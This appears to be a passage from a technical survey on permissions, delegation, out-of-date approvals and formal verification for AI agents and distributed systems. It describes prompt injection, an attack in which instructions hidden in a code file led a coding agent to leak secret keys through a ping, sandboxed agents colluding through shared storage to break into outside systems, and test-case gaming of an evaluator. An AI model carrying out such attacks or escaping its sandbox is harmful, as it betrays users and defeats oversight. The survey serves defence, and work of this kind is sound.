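A permission limits which actions a component may take, on what, for how long and on whose behalf. It rules out some commands in advance, whereas an arbiter chooses between commands that components have already issued. For example, if the energy-saving application may never lower the power of a cell that is receiving phones, nobody has to detect or arbitrate that conflict.

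*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses permissions this way. A coding agent writes programs and an evaluator scores them. If the agent could read the evaluator's test cases, it could write a program that passed those cases and failed on others. A check before every tool call therefore stops the agent from reading the evaluator's files.

Most recent work on permissions concerns language-model agents, partly because attackers can redirect them by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document. This is called prompt injection. An agent that holds its user's full login can then carry out the attacker's wishes with the user's authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and applying two older principles from operating systems:

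- **Least privilege:** each component has only the permissions that its task requires.
- **Complete mediation:** a checker outside the component examines every request, and no request can bypass it.

### One payment request from start to finish

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that works this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Maria $50 for a bill, and the agent proposes the transfer. AgentCap's policy engine runs seven checks in order:

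1. The agent is not suspended.
2. The requested tool is in the catalogue.
3. The recipient's name comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request. If it appears only in untrusted text, such as a note on an old transaction, the engine refuses.
4. The agent's declared purpose is one that the policy allows for this tool, here paying a bill or sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score, which falls after refusals and suspicious results, is at least 0.8.
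6. The agent already holds permission to read the account balance.
7. The new permission would not complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds.

If the request passes every check, the engine issues a signed token that allows one transfer within 30 seconds. A separate gateway checks the token again just before it forwards the call to the bank's tool. The agent could lie about its purpose in step 4, so the check in that step only ties the token to one stated purpose. Step 3 gives more protection against an attacker who has changed the recipient.

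The token identifies the agent and the session. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) also passes the user's identity with each request, so the log can show that Alice accessed a file through a particular agent.

AgentCap creates the log entry in the same branch of code that makes the decision, so the two cannot differ. When it refuses a request, it records the agent, the permission requested and the reason, and multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.7. One refusal therefore lowers the default starting score of 0.8 to 0.56. Each normal result then raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1, so the agent would need 79 normal results before it could get another token for sending money.

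### Why adding a policy can only narrow access

Several policies often apply to one request. Rajagopalan and Rao combine them by intersection, which means that an action must satisfy every policy. They also use deny-overrides, so a denial in any policy defeats permission in the others. Here is an example with a company policy and a team policy:

| | Company | Team | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed files | All finance files | Invoices and payroll | Invoices and payroll |
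| Denied files | Payroll | None | Payroll |
| Largest payment | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The team's agents can read invoices and pay up to $2,000. In symbols, let R be a policy's allowed resources, D its denied resources and C its other limits. Then

P₁ ∩ P₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, D₁ ∪ D₂, the tighter of C₁ and C₂).

Any action that the combined policy permits uses a resource that is in both allowed sets and in neither denied set, and the action meets the tighter limits. P₁ and P₂ would therefore each permit it on their own. So the combined policy never permits an action that either policy forbids, and the same argument applies to each additional policy.

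The guarantee covers adding a policy, but not editing or losing one. In Rajagopalan and Rao's system, a missing policy imposes no restrictions, so deleting a policy by mistake could widen access. The system allows no overrides because an override would break the proof. For emergencies, administrators create a temporary group with an end date.

### When a wider permission breaks a task

Permissions are more complicated when components can use them up. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language in which each permission can have a limited number of uses. Every action needs one permission from the user's list and one from the application's list. In each list, the system uses the first matching permission that still has uses left.

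Suppose the first entry in a list of permissions lets an agent delete file B once, and the second lets it delete file A once. The agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first entry to cover either file, deleting A uses up that entry, and the agent can no longer delete B afterward. The change breaks a legitimate task and also allows a new action, deleting A twice.

A better method of choosing which permission to use would not always help. If one permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, a request for A must use up one of them. The right choice depends on whether the agent will ask for B or C next, which the system cannot know.

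Shivakumar and colleagues check whether a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. They wrote 51 test revisions, and the checks approved all 21 that preserved the required tasks and none of the 30 that did not. In a separate timing test, most checks took about a tenth of a second. A revision that passes can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two preserved every old task but also let the agent send the report twice.

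### How permitted actions combine into a leak

Suppose a records agent is allowed to read customer records and write to a shared folder, and a mail agent is allowed to read that folder and send email outside the company. Neither agent can leak a record alone, but together they can if the records agent copies a record into the folder and the mail agent sends it.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) formally defines this kind of failure as one in which the system permits each action in a sequence when it happens, but the whole sequence breaks a rule, such as "no customer record leaves the company." The paper also covers cases where several sequences together break a rule that none of them breaks alone.

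Dividing permissions among more agents does not by itself limit what they can do together. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) models cases in which an action's conditions depend on the state of the system but not on who holds the permission. In these cases, a group of agents can reach exactly the states that one agent with all their permissions could reach. Reviewers who approve each agent separately will miss these combined effects. One agent may also write something that another uses much later.

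*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents in separate sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages. The sandboxes restricted direct internet connections, but the service could make outside requests for the agents. The agents also communicated through storage on the service that they could all write to. They went on to break into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

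An agent can also leak a conclusion that no single source contains. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), an agent that combines customer records, support tickets, messages and code changes may infer a commercial secret, even if it was allowed to read each source. The paper lists possible remedies, including limits on the number of queries and human approval of sensitive conclusions, but presents none as settled.

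### Forbidden combinations

Administrators can forbid an agent from holding two permissions together, such as reading private records and sending outside mail. AgentCap enforces these bans when it issues tokens, and it checks every pair of permissions in the policy before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, six of the 28 pairs were forbidden, and none of the permitted pairs combined sensitive data with an outside channel. The check also showed that no agent could use the permission to delete a customer, because its prerequisites conflicted with the forbidden combinations.

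AgentCap turns a ban on combining three or more groups of permissions into bans on each pair, which can be too strict. In the earlier example of the robot vacuum that unlocked the front door, three rules were dangerous together, but any two were harmless. Pairwise bans would forbid all three pairs.

If the bans apply to each agent separately, they also don't cover what agents can do by sharing information. The records agent can still pass a customer's details to the mail agent, even though neither has both permissions.

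### Tracking where data came from

The system can close this gap by attaching a label to the data and keeping it there as the data moves. In Agenra, a label contains a sensitivity level s, a set of categories C and a mark t that is true if the source is trusted. When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the label

(max(s₁, s₂), C₁ ∪ C₂, t₁ ∧ t₂).

When an agent combines two inputs, the result is as sensitive as the more sensitive input, belongs to every category that either input belongs to, and counts as trusted only if both inputs do. If an agent adds public text to a confidential record, the whole text becomes confidential. A rule that outgoing mail must be public then stops any agent from sending it.

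Sometimes an agent needs to release part of a confidential document. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of sending Alice the public parts of a private report. A trusted program removes the private fields and labels the result public. The agent gets Alice's address from a designated directory, and the policy permits only one attempt to send the report.

If a message needed only a public label, the agent could send Alice any public text, including text from an attacker. Another rule therefore requires the message to come from the program that removes private fields. The agent could still run the attacker's text through that program, so the designers also have to restrict the program's input.

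Labels must also account for who will receive the data. For example, a payroll agent may be allowed to see a salary that should be hidden from a scheduling agent. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) therefore bases the decision whether to share data on both the recipient and the data's sensitivity.

Language models make labels harder to use because they mix all their inputs. At present, a system has to assume that a model's output carries the labels of everything the model read. After the model has read a few documents, almost every output may be too sensitive to send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem.

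### Counting what a component can reach through others

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes reviewing an agent's permissions together with those of the agents it can influence. Reviewers draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. Two agents that can exchange messages get arrows in both directions. The agent's "effective autonomy" is the set of all actions available to it and to every agent it can reach along the arrows:

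E(U) = all actions of U and of every agent reachable from U.

In the mail example, the records agent can influence the mail agent through the shared folder, so its effective autonomy includes sending outside mail, although it has no permission to do so itself. The mail agent's effective autonomy does not include reading customer records, because it cannot write anything that the records agent reads.

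Parisel keeps the graph manageable by dropping arrows between resources that are close together in the organisation. The distance between two resources is 2^−(2D+1) times a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both. In Parisel's example, sensitive resources in finance and engineering are 0.219 apart, while two within the same finance team are 0.014 apart. With a threshold of 0.219, only the first pair is far enough apart for an arrow.

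The graph can also reveal a weak approval process. In the same example, one agent requests access to a file and writes the supporting evidence. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant access. The first agent cannot approve its own request, but it can influence the agent that decides, so the method flags the pair.

An arrow shows only possible influence, and Parisel gives no measurements from a working system. The method may also flag too much, because if two-way message arrows link all of a team's agents, each agent has the same effective autonomy as the whole team.

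### Delegation and revocation

An agent may need to pass a permission to another agent to get a task done. AgentCap requires each grant to stay within the limits of the one it came from. For instance, a supervisor might pass on permission to read customer records as follows:

| | Supervisor | Worker | Worker's assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls allowed | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Expires after the start | 60 s | 40 s | 20 s |
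| Further delegations allowed | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A delegated permission may allow no more calls and last no longer than the permission it came from, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The chain of delegations therefore has to end, and no worker in it can have a wider permission than the supervisor. But these conditions do not limit the total number of calls across several workers. A supervisor allowed five calls could grant five to each of two workers unless the gateway also counted their calls together.

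AgentCap keeps the action and resource the same at every delegation step, so a supervisor with access to all records cannot delegate access to just one. Authenticated Workflows can narrow the resource. It gives the delegate only access that both the delegator grants and the delegate's own policy already permits.

Each time the assistant uses its token, AgentCap checks every grant back to the original one and looks for revocations at each step. If an administrator revokes the supervisor's token, the worker and the assistant also lose access. The gateway repeats the check because an earlier result may be out of date.

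Common tools for building agents often leave such controls to the developer. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegation. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, had rules for authorisation but did not require permissions to narrow each time one agent delegated to another.

Agents with narrow permissions can still pass on a task incorrectly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that small misunderstandings can spread down a chain of agents when each accepts any request that breaks no firm rule. They suggest that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them.

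### Approvals that go out of date

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires a senior person's approval. The agent's approval was valid when given but no longer justifies the payment.

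Their system records every fact and rule that an approval relied on. If one of them changes, the approval lapses, and the system decides again. It also checks the approval immediately before payment. No new information may enter the record between that check and the payment, because the approval could otherwise go out of date, as the slow Enactor's check did in the DynamoDB outage.

Checking each part of an approval separately is not enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gives an example with two approvals of a ticket:

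- Approval 3 covers version 7 of the ticket and is still in force.
- Approval 4 covers version 8, but someone has revoked it.

The ticket is now at version 8. A request that combines approval 3 with the version number from approval 4 would pass if the system checked each part separately, because approval 3 is in force and version 8 is current. But no valid approval covers version 8, so the system must also check that the approval in a request covers the version it names.

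*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends rechecking the item to be acted on, the policy, the agent's authority, the approval's scope, and whether the approval has already been used, all in one indivisible step just before an action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) combines the tool that checks something with the tool that acts on it, so the agent has no time to do anything in between.

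Physical systems keep changing while a component waits for approval. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies this delay in control systems where a language model judges each proposed action. A command may be safe when the model starts to assess it but unsafe by the time it reaches the equipment.

Bhadane and colleagues compared their system with one that approved each action once and never rechecked it. They wrote 42 cases containing 43 proposed actions, 23 of which should not have gone ahead given the final facts. The single-check system let 15 of those 23 take effect, and theirs let through one. That action was a payment, and the facts changed after it was sent but before it was complete.

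The improvement required more human work, with 14 actions sent to a person instead of 5. The comparison also favoured the new system because the system it was compared with could not recheck anything. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check of the $5,000 limit just before payment would have caught the revised claim.

The choice of which changes cancel an approval also matters. In five further cases with many irrelevant updates, a version that reacted to every change made 74 new decisions and cancelled five approvals unnecessarily. The version that tracked only relevant facts did neither. But if designers leave a relevant fact off the list of facts to track, an outdated approval will remain in force.

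### Test results and costs

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks containing hidden instructions meant to make an agent misuse its tools. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how AgentCap affected tasks without an attack.

| Test | Model | Attacks succeeding without AgentCap | Attacks succeeding with AgentCap | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
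|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | −2.0 points |

This is strong evidence that permissions can stop these particular attacks. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapted to the defence. They wrote the policies in advance, using descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, but in everyday use an agent may receive requests that nobody anticipated when writing its policy.

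Another system, Progent, had the language model write the policies during the test. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with AgentCap's 78%. Its policies often blocked legitimate calls whose details the model had not predicted.

Rajagopalan and Rao report that, in 174 test cases, Authenticated Workflows blocked every violation and no legitimate action. They designed the tests themselves, and Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security. Their proofs also assume that the checkers work correctly and that no one can bypass them.

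The results for Agenra are more mixed. In one set of trials, attacks caused an unguarded Qwen model to send private data in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes model in one of 20. Agenra prevented all of these leaks, but so did a simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand for the task. Under attack, Qwen completed the task in 5 of 20 runs and Hermes in 10 of 20, with or without a guard. In further trials with newer Claude models, no attacks succeeded even without a guard, so those trials could not show any security benefit.

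The checks take little time. AgentCap typically needs 0.07 milliseconds to issue a token, 0.08 to verify one and 0.15 to check a chain of three delegations. Authenticated Workflows adds less than a millisecond to a local tool call. An optional language-model check of the content would add 150 to 500 milliseconds. For most agents, the larger drawbacks are the work of writing policies, the legitimate tasks that the policies block, and the time people spend on extra approvals.

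### Mistakes in the policies

A system that enforces its policy perfectly will also enforce the policy's mistakes. For example, the coding agent Claude Code used to ask a person before running many commands that could send data elsewhere, but it ran the network command "ping" without asking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and put them in the address it pinged. The computer sent the keys out when it looked up the address.

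Many policies are first written in ordinary language, and translating them into code is another source of error. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) notes that language models may invent users or resources, leave out conditions, or write a valid policy with the wrong meaning. Based on tests of a translation system on 372 policy statements, the paper concludes that interpreting the language is harder than writing the code.

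Automatic tests can miss these errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that an earlier translation system's five tests caught only 9.2% of the errors researchers deliberately put into correct policies. The new system has the language model fill in a template, which a program with fixed rules then converts into a policy. This prevents errors in the conversion, but the model can still fill in the template incorrectly.

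*AutoCedar* (2026) uses a formal verifier to guide the language model towards a correct policy. However, the system also produces the properties that the verifier checks, so if it misinterprets the request, the policy and the properties may contain the same mistake. The paper therefore includes 200 cases with known correct policies to test whether policies that pass the verifier match the request.

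No formal check can fully remove this uncertainty, because people often leave words such as "sensitive" undefined. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts this but argues that written policies still have advantages over a model's judgement. People can read them, programs can analyse them, and a stricter version still forbids everything the earlier one did, as long as the enforcement rules stay the same.

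The evidence supports this reply for known mistakes. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against AgentCap's tool checks involved details that the policy had failed to protect, so policy writers could identify what to add. Analysis can also find mistakes that make a policy too strict. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to policies and found that 22 blocked useful tasks, five allowed forbidden actions and two did both. Another 31 did not change the results of the analysis, and the system rejected the remaining seven as invalid.

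A requirement that nobody wrote down is harder to find. The first version of Agenra's report policy did not require the message to come from the program that removed private fields. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their trials, this policy allowed five that it should have blocked. The hand-written guard blocked all five. Once the missing rule was added, the policy blocked them too, and all six legitimate ways of delivering the report still worked.

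## Verifying the combined system before it runs

Engineers can test a combination of components before it goes live, but a test covers only the orders and timings that occur while it runs. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including rare timings like the one behind the DynamoDB outage. However, a proof applies to a description of the system, which the real system may not match.

### Contracts between components

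A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. For example, a heating controller might guarantee at least 19 °C on the assumption that the windows are closed and the outside temperature is above −10 °C. If someone opens a window, the room may fall below 19 °C without the controller breaching its contract.

In a chain, let G₁ be one component's guarantee, A₂ the next component's assumption, and E the facts about the environment that hold whatever the components do. Engineers have to show that

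G₁ ∧ E ⇒ A₂.

If this holds at every hand-over and E also implies the first component's assumption, every guarantee in the chain holds. Engineers can later replace a component without rechecking the others, as long as the new one satisfies the same contract.

Suppose a test component takes the newest version of a program, tests it for 20 minutes and reports "pass". A release component then installs the newest version on the servers. Their contracts meet at this point:

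- **Guarantee of the test component:** after a "pass", the version that was newest when testing began has passed.
- **Assumption of the release component:** the version that is newest at installation has passed.

Testing of version 41 begins at 10:00. At 10:12 a coding agent adds version 42. At 10:20 the test component reports "pass", and the release component installs version 42, which nobody has tested. The implication fails because nothing in E prevents a new version from being added during the 20 minutes of testing.

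Blocking new versions during testing would ensure that the release component installs the version that was tested, but it would hold up everyone else's work. It is usually better to change the components' contracts so that the test component reports "version 41 passed" and the release component installs the version named in the report. The installed version is then the tested one, as long as nobody can change the contents of version 41 afterwards. To make sure of that, the report can identify the version by a fingerprint computed from its code. If the installation also downloads the newest copy of some library, the fingerprint has to cover the library too.

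### Contracts for components that run side by side

Components that share state can affect one another at any moment, not only at hand-overs. Computer scientists handle this with rely and guarantee conditions, which *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency* (2026) defines as relations between the state before a change and the state after it. A component's rely condition limits the changes others may make while it works, and its guarantee condition limits the changes it makes itself. Each component's guarantee must imply the rely condition of every other component.

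This method would have exposed the DynamoDB fault. Let p be the number of the active plan before another Enactor changes it, and p′ the number afterwards. An Enactor that has checked plan 100 and is about to apply it relies on p′ ≤ 100. The other Enactors can guarantee at most that they install only newer plans (p′ > p). A change from plan 99 to plan 140 satisfies that guarantee but violates the rely condition, so the proof fails.

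For some algorithms, suitable conditions are hard to find. *The Complexity of Interference* (2026) examines a garbage collector, which frees memory while a program is running and changing which memory it uses. The collector might free memory that is in use, much as DynamoDB's clean-up process deleted a plan that had just come back into use. The paper adds a separate property to connect the program's guarantee to the collector's rely condition.

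### Safe controllers that break a limit together

Components that are each proven safe can be unsafe when run in sequence. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (Ahmad and Leahy, 2026) gives an example in which a point x on a line must stay between 0 and 1. Two controllers take turns moving the point at any velocity from −1 to 1. The first controller's safety filter enforces only x ≥ 0, and the second's enforces only x ≤ 1.

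The first filter permits any command that satisfies

u ≥ −αx,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the point gets to 0, the more slowly it may move left, so it never crosses.

The point starts at 0.5, and the first controller moves it right at speed 1 for 2 seconds. Because this moves the point away from 0, the filter never intervenes. The point passes the other limit, x = 1, after half a second and ends at 2.5. The second controller then starts from a position that its proof does not cover. In terms of contracts, the first controller guarantees x ≥ 0, which does not imply the second's assumption that x ≤ 1.

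The remedy is to enforce both limits in one filter, whichever controller is active:

−αx ≤ u ≤ α(1 − x).

With α = 2, the highest permitted speed is 1 at the start and falls as the point moves right. After 2 seconds the point has reached only about 0.99. The filter can always find a command, because standing still satisfies both conditions anywhere between 0 and 1.

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. In the drone's corridor, for example, no speed met both requirements. A filter that enforces both has no acceptable command to choose, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do in that case.

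Ahmad and Leahy compared three designs in 3,000 simulated trips by a wheeled robot. Each trip had two to five limits and two to six phases, with a different target in each phase.

| What the filter enforced | Trips that stayed within all limits |
|---|---|
| One limit per phase | Under 10% with six phases, however many limits there were |
| All limits, as separate conditions | 58% with five limits and six phases |
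| All limits, merged into one condition | 100% in every setting |

The separate conditions sometimes conflicted, and the filter then let the controller's original command through. Stopping the robot instead might have given better results.

The merged condition uses a smooth version of the smallest margin. If h₁ to hₖ are the distances to the k limits and ε is a small constant, the combined margin is

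h = −ε ln(e^(−h₁/ε) + … + e^(−hₖ/ε)).

h is never larger than the smallest of the k margins, so every limit holds if h is at least 0. Ahmad and Leahy subtract a further ε ln k as a buffer. With two limits and ε = 0.05, the point on the line would have to stop about 0.035 short of 1.

They prove that any sequence of controllers with this filter stays within all the limits, as long as the filter can always find a permitted command. They did not prove that this condition holds for the robot, but they checked it during the simulations. Every trip also started inside all the limits and had targets inside them, so no trip had requirements that were impossible from the start.

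### Model checking the DynamoDB race

A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach. Engineers describe the system by listing the variables that make up a state, their starting values and the possible steps. The checker tries every possible step from the starting state, then repeats this from each new state it reaches. In each state it tests an invariant, a condition that must always hold. If the invariant fails, the checker prints the steps that led to that state.

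Soon after the outage, Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, published a model for the checker Spin, based on AWS's public report. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* then rebuilt it in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems. The TLA+ model's state records the queue of new plans, the active plan, the deleted plans, and which plan each Enactor holds and how far it has got. There are four kinds of step:

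1. The Planner adds a plan to the queue.
2. An idle Enactor takes the next plan from the queue.
3. An Enactor makes its plan the active one, unless someone has deleted that plan.
4. An Enactor deletes old plans and becomes idle again.

The invariant is that the active plan is never among the deleted ones. In the following run, suppose the clean-up deletes plans at least two behind the one the Enactor has just applied, and the Planner has already written plans 1, 2 and 3.

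| Step | Active plan | Deleted plans |
|---|---|---|
| Enactor 1 takes plan 1 and stalls | None | None |
| Enactor 2 takes plan 2 and applies it | 2 | None |
| Enactor 2 cleans up, and plan 1 is too recent to delete | 2 | None |
| Enactor 2 takes plan 3 and applies it | 3 | None |
| Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 | None |
| Enactor 2 cleans up | 1 | 1 |

The last state breaks the invariant. An ordinary test would be unlikely to produce this order, because Enactor 1 has to stall while the other Enactor completes two rounds of work, and then act between two particular steps. If each Enactor handles one plan in three steps, the steps can occur in 20 orders with two Enactors and 1,680 with three. Spin had stored 23,201 states when it reported the fault in Younas's model, which had one Planner and two Enactors.

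Neither model includes a reason for an Enactor to stall. DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, attributes the delay to unusually slow access to a lock. The models can omit the cause because a model checker tries every order of steps, including those in which one Enactor waits a long time.

### Why the race vanishes in a coarser model

The TLA+ model began as ChatGPT's translation of Younas's model. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one step, and the checker found no fault. If an Enactor takes a plan, applies it and cleans up in a single step, no other Enactor can act partway through, so the plan cannot go out of date. The checker found the race once the model split the job into three steps.

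Younas fixed the fault in the Spin model by making the critical statements run as one uninterrupted step. Such a change represents a repair only if the real system also prevents other components from acting between those statements; otherwise, it hides the fault. The real Enactors took separate steps so that a slow update would not hold up the others, and forcing them to take turns would bring back some of that delay.

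A model checker treats each step in the model as indivisible, so it cannot detect when a step could be interrupted in the real system. Someone who knows the real system has to justify modeling each step as indivisible.

### Would anyone have thought of the invariant?

It is unclear whether anyone would have written down "never delete the active plan" before the outage, though the rule seems obvious now. Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. The first invariant in the Spin model was a more complicated rule that the service's name must still work if an older plan has replaced a newer one. Younas added the simpler rule after rereading AWS's report, which mentions that the active plan was deleted.

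Still, the rule does not depend on any detail of this outage. Any component that deletes things, whether plans, files or memory, should leave alone what other components are using. An engineer could have applied this rule to the clean-up process without foreseeing how an old plan might become active again, because the model checker is used to find that sequence of events.

A more serious difficulty is that the system changed after it was designed. Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) reports that AWS engineers built a TLA+ model after the outage and found that the original design had no race, but later changes had introduced one. A check at design time would therefore have passed even with the right invariant. To catch the race, engineers would have had to update the model and repeat the check after each change. AWS used its AI assistant, Amazon Q, to compare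 the model with the code, which could make such updates easier.

Engineers also have to choose what to model. In a TLA+ mailing list discussion of the outage, Markus quoted a DynamoDB paper reporting that model checking had caught subtle bugs in the service's core replication protocol before release. The race was outside that protocol, in the software that manages the service's addresses. Model checking could have found it, but only if engineers had modelled the address software in small enough steps and kept the model current.

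### Checking Kubernetes configurations with Kivi

Liu and colleagues, who described the endless eviction loop in Kubernetes, built Kivi to find such failures before a cluster runs. A user supplies the cluster's settings, the events to consider (such as maintenance or a machine failure), and the properties that should hold. Kivi translates these into a model for Spin, which explores the possible orders of events and controller actions. If Spin finds a violation, Kivi reports the steps that lead to it.

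Kivi covers six controllers. Liu and colleagues wrote the models by hand, mostly from the source code, and kept only the logic that affects other components. For example, they reduced the scheduler's 3,826 lines of code to a 783-line model. Kivi checks where copies of a program run, how many there are, whether they start and stop as intended, and whether the cluster oscillates. To save time, it reports an oscillation once the same events have repeated three times, even though some such cycles might eventually stop.

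A real cluster may have thousands of copies, far too many for an exhaustive search. Kivi therefore starts with a tiny cluster and gradually enlarges it, on the assumption that a faulty configuration will also fail at a small size. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight failures from real clusters:

| Failure | Smallest failing cluster in Kivi | Cluster in the original report |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy processor use at start-up makes the autoscaler add copies up to its maximum | 1 machine, 3 copies | 150 or more copies |
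| A new settings file omits the number of copies, which falls to the default of one | 1 machine, 2 copies | 3 copies |
| Two strict spreading rules leave the sixth copy with nowhere to run | 3 machines, 6 copies | 3 machines, 6 copies |
| The scheduler keeps placing busy copies on one machine, which crashes | 2 machines, 5 copies | Not known |
| The scheduler's settings clash with a descheduler rule against duplicate copies | 2 machines, 4 copies | 5 machines, 10 copies |
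| Copies stay unevenly spread after maintenance, and a machine failure then stops too many | 2 machines, 2 copies | 3 machines, 3 copies |
| One setting sends a copy to a machine and another evicts it from there | 1 machine, 1 copy | 5 copies |
| The scheduler and descheduler treat spreading rules differently and cause the eviction loop | 3 machines, 6 copies | 5 machines, 10 or more copies |

The last case shows why a small cluster can be enough to expose a contradiction between rules. Putting two copies on each of three machines spreads them evenly across machines, but if one machine is in one class and two are in the other, the classes have two and four copies. The same contradiction arises with five machines and ten copies.

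Kivi found all eight failures and reported none in the corrected configurations. On a laptop, most checks took less than 100 seconds and all took less than 25 minutes. Without the small-scale method, the three cases that Liu and colleagues timed took more than 10,000 seconds, even for clusters of 50 machines or fewer.

They also reproduced seven of the failures in real clusters and compared the order of events with Kivi's. In the four cases without unpredictable events, the two orders matched completely. The lowest match was 81.6%, in the autoscaling case, partly because the model left out a delay before the autoscaler removes copies.

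Kivi also revealed two faults in the descheduler's code. The descheduler checked each spreading rule separately, so it evicted copies even when no arrangement could satisfy all the rules, a fault that a maintainer confirmed to Liu and colleagues. It also counted full machines as available when deciding which duplicates to evict. Users had previously discussed both as configuration problems.

### What Kivi leaves unproved

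Every failure in the eight cases could be reproduced with at most three machines and about three copies per machine. Liu and colleagues doubled both figures, so Kivi by default checks up to six machines of each type and six copies per machine. They tested Kivi on the same eight cases they had used to set these limits. If Kivi finds no failure, that is good evidence that a configuration has no failure of these kinds, but it is not proof for larger clusters.

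Liu and colleagues give examples of failures that could go undetected because of the limits. An application may fail only when the total number of requests passes some fixed level, which a small cluster never reaches. The proportion of machines that fail also matters, because operators notice at once when one of three machines fails but may not notice the loss of one in fifty while the problem gets worse.

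Failures do not always become easier to find as a cluster grows. In the eviction case, the violation appeared and disappeared as the mix of machine types changed. Kivi therefore checks every combination within its limits, 1,764 in that case. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of machine and program types, so a very varied cluster could still have too many for Kivi to check.

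Kivi also treats each pass through a controller's loop as one indivisible step, because a pass is usually very short. It can therefore find conflicts between whole passes, such as the eviction loop, but not faults that occur when one controller acts in the middle of another's pass. The same simplification hid the DynamoDB race, where the Enactors were also normally fast.

*Garen* (2026) describes how to make this simplification true by changing the cluster manager so that each controller's pass takes effect as a single unit. The paper analyses 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers that left their records inconsistent. Many remain unresolved, and proposed fixes are often not accepted because they would break existing software or slow it down.

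Other models include faults that Kivi leaves out, such as controller crashes. *KUBEDIRECT* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models a chain of controllers that pass messages directly instead of through Kubernetes's central server. One sets the number of copies, the next creates them, the scheduler assigns them to machines, and a program on each machine starts them. In the TLA+ model, any of the four can crash and lose its connections. One invariant is that no copy may belong to two machines.

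Qi and colleagues also verified that the chain eventually reaches the requested state. Any such result must assume that broken connections recover, because a permanently disconnected scheduler cannot place anything.

All of these results depend on how closely the model matches the software. One way to check is to compare a trace of the real system's actions with the steps the model allows, as *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) does. A mismatch reveals an error in either the model or the system, but a match shows only that the two agree on the events in that trace.

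### What changes with learned components

Engineers can write a model of a scheduler by reading its code, but they cannot do the same with the weights of a learned component. They can test how often the component meets a guarantee, but this doesn't prove that it always will. If each of ten hand-overs in a chain breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs, then at most 10% of runs contain a broken guarantee, which is the sum of the individual limits. This holds even if the failures are related.

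This bound is useful only if the 1% figure holds inside the pipeline. If engineers measured it on a component running alone, that component may fail more often when other components supply its inputs. Changing one component can also invalidate the test results for the components after it.

Language-model agents cause further difficulties. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software can retry a request safely by attaching the same identifier, so that the receiver ignores duplicates. An agent may write a different request when it retries. If the identifier is computed from the request, it will no longer match the original, and a payment could go out twice. Software can also check that a stored record is undamaged, but an undamaged note in an agent's memory may still be false.

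Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to its earliest fault. In 71 runs, that fault lay in the agents' goals, plans, evidence or memory. Checks on message format or file integrity would not reliably catch such faults, because a wrong plan can still be well formed.

They list task contracts among the measures that could have addressed most of the failures. Such a contract specifies the result to achieve, the conditions to preserve, the permitted actions and the budget before work starts. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for the remaining 81 turns.

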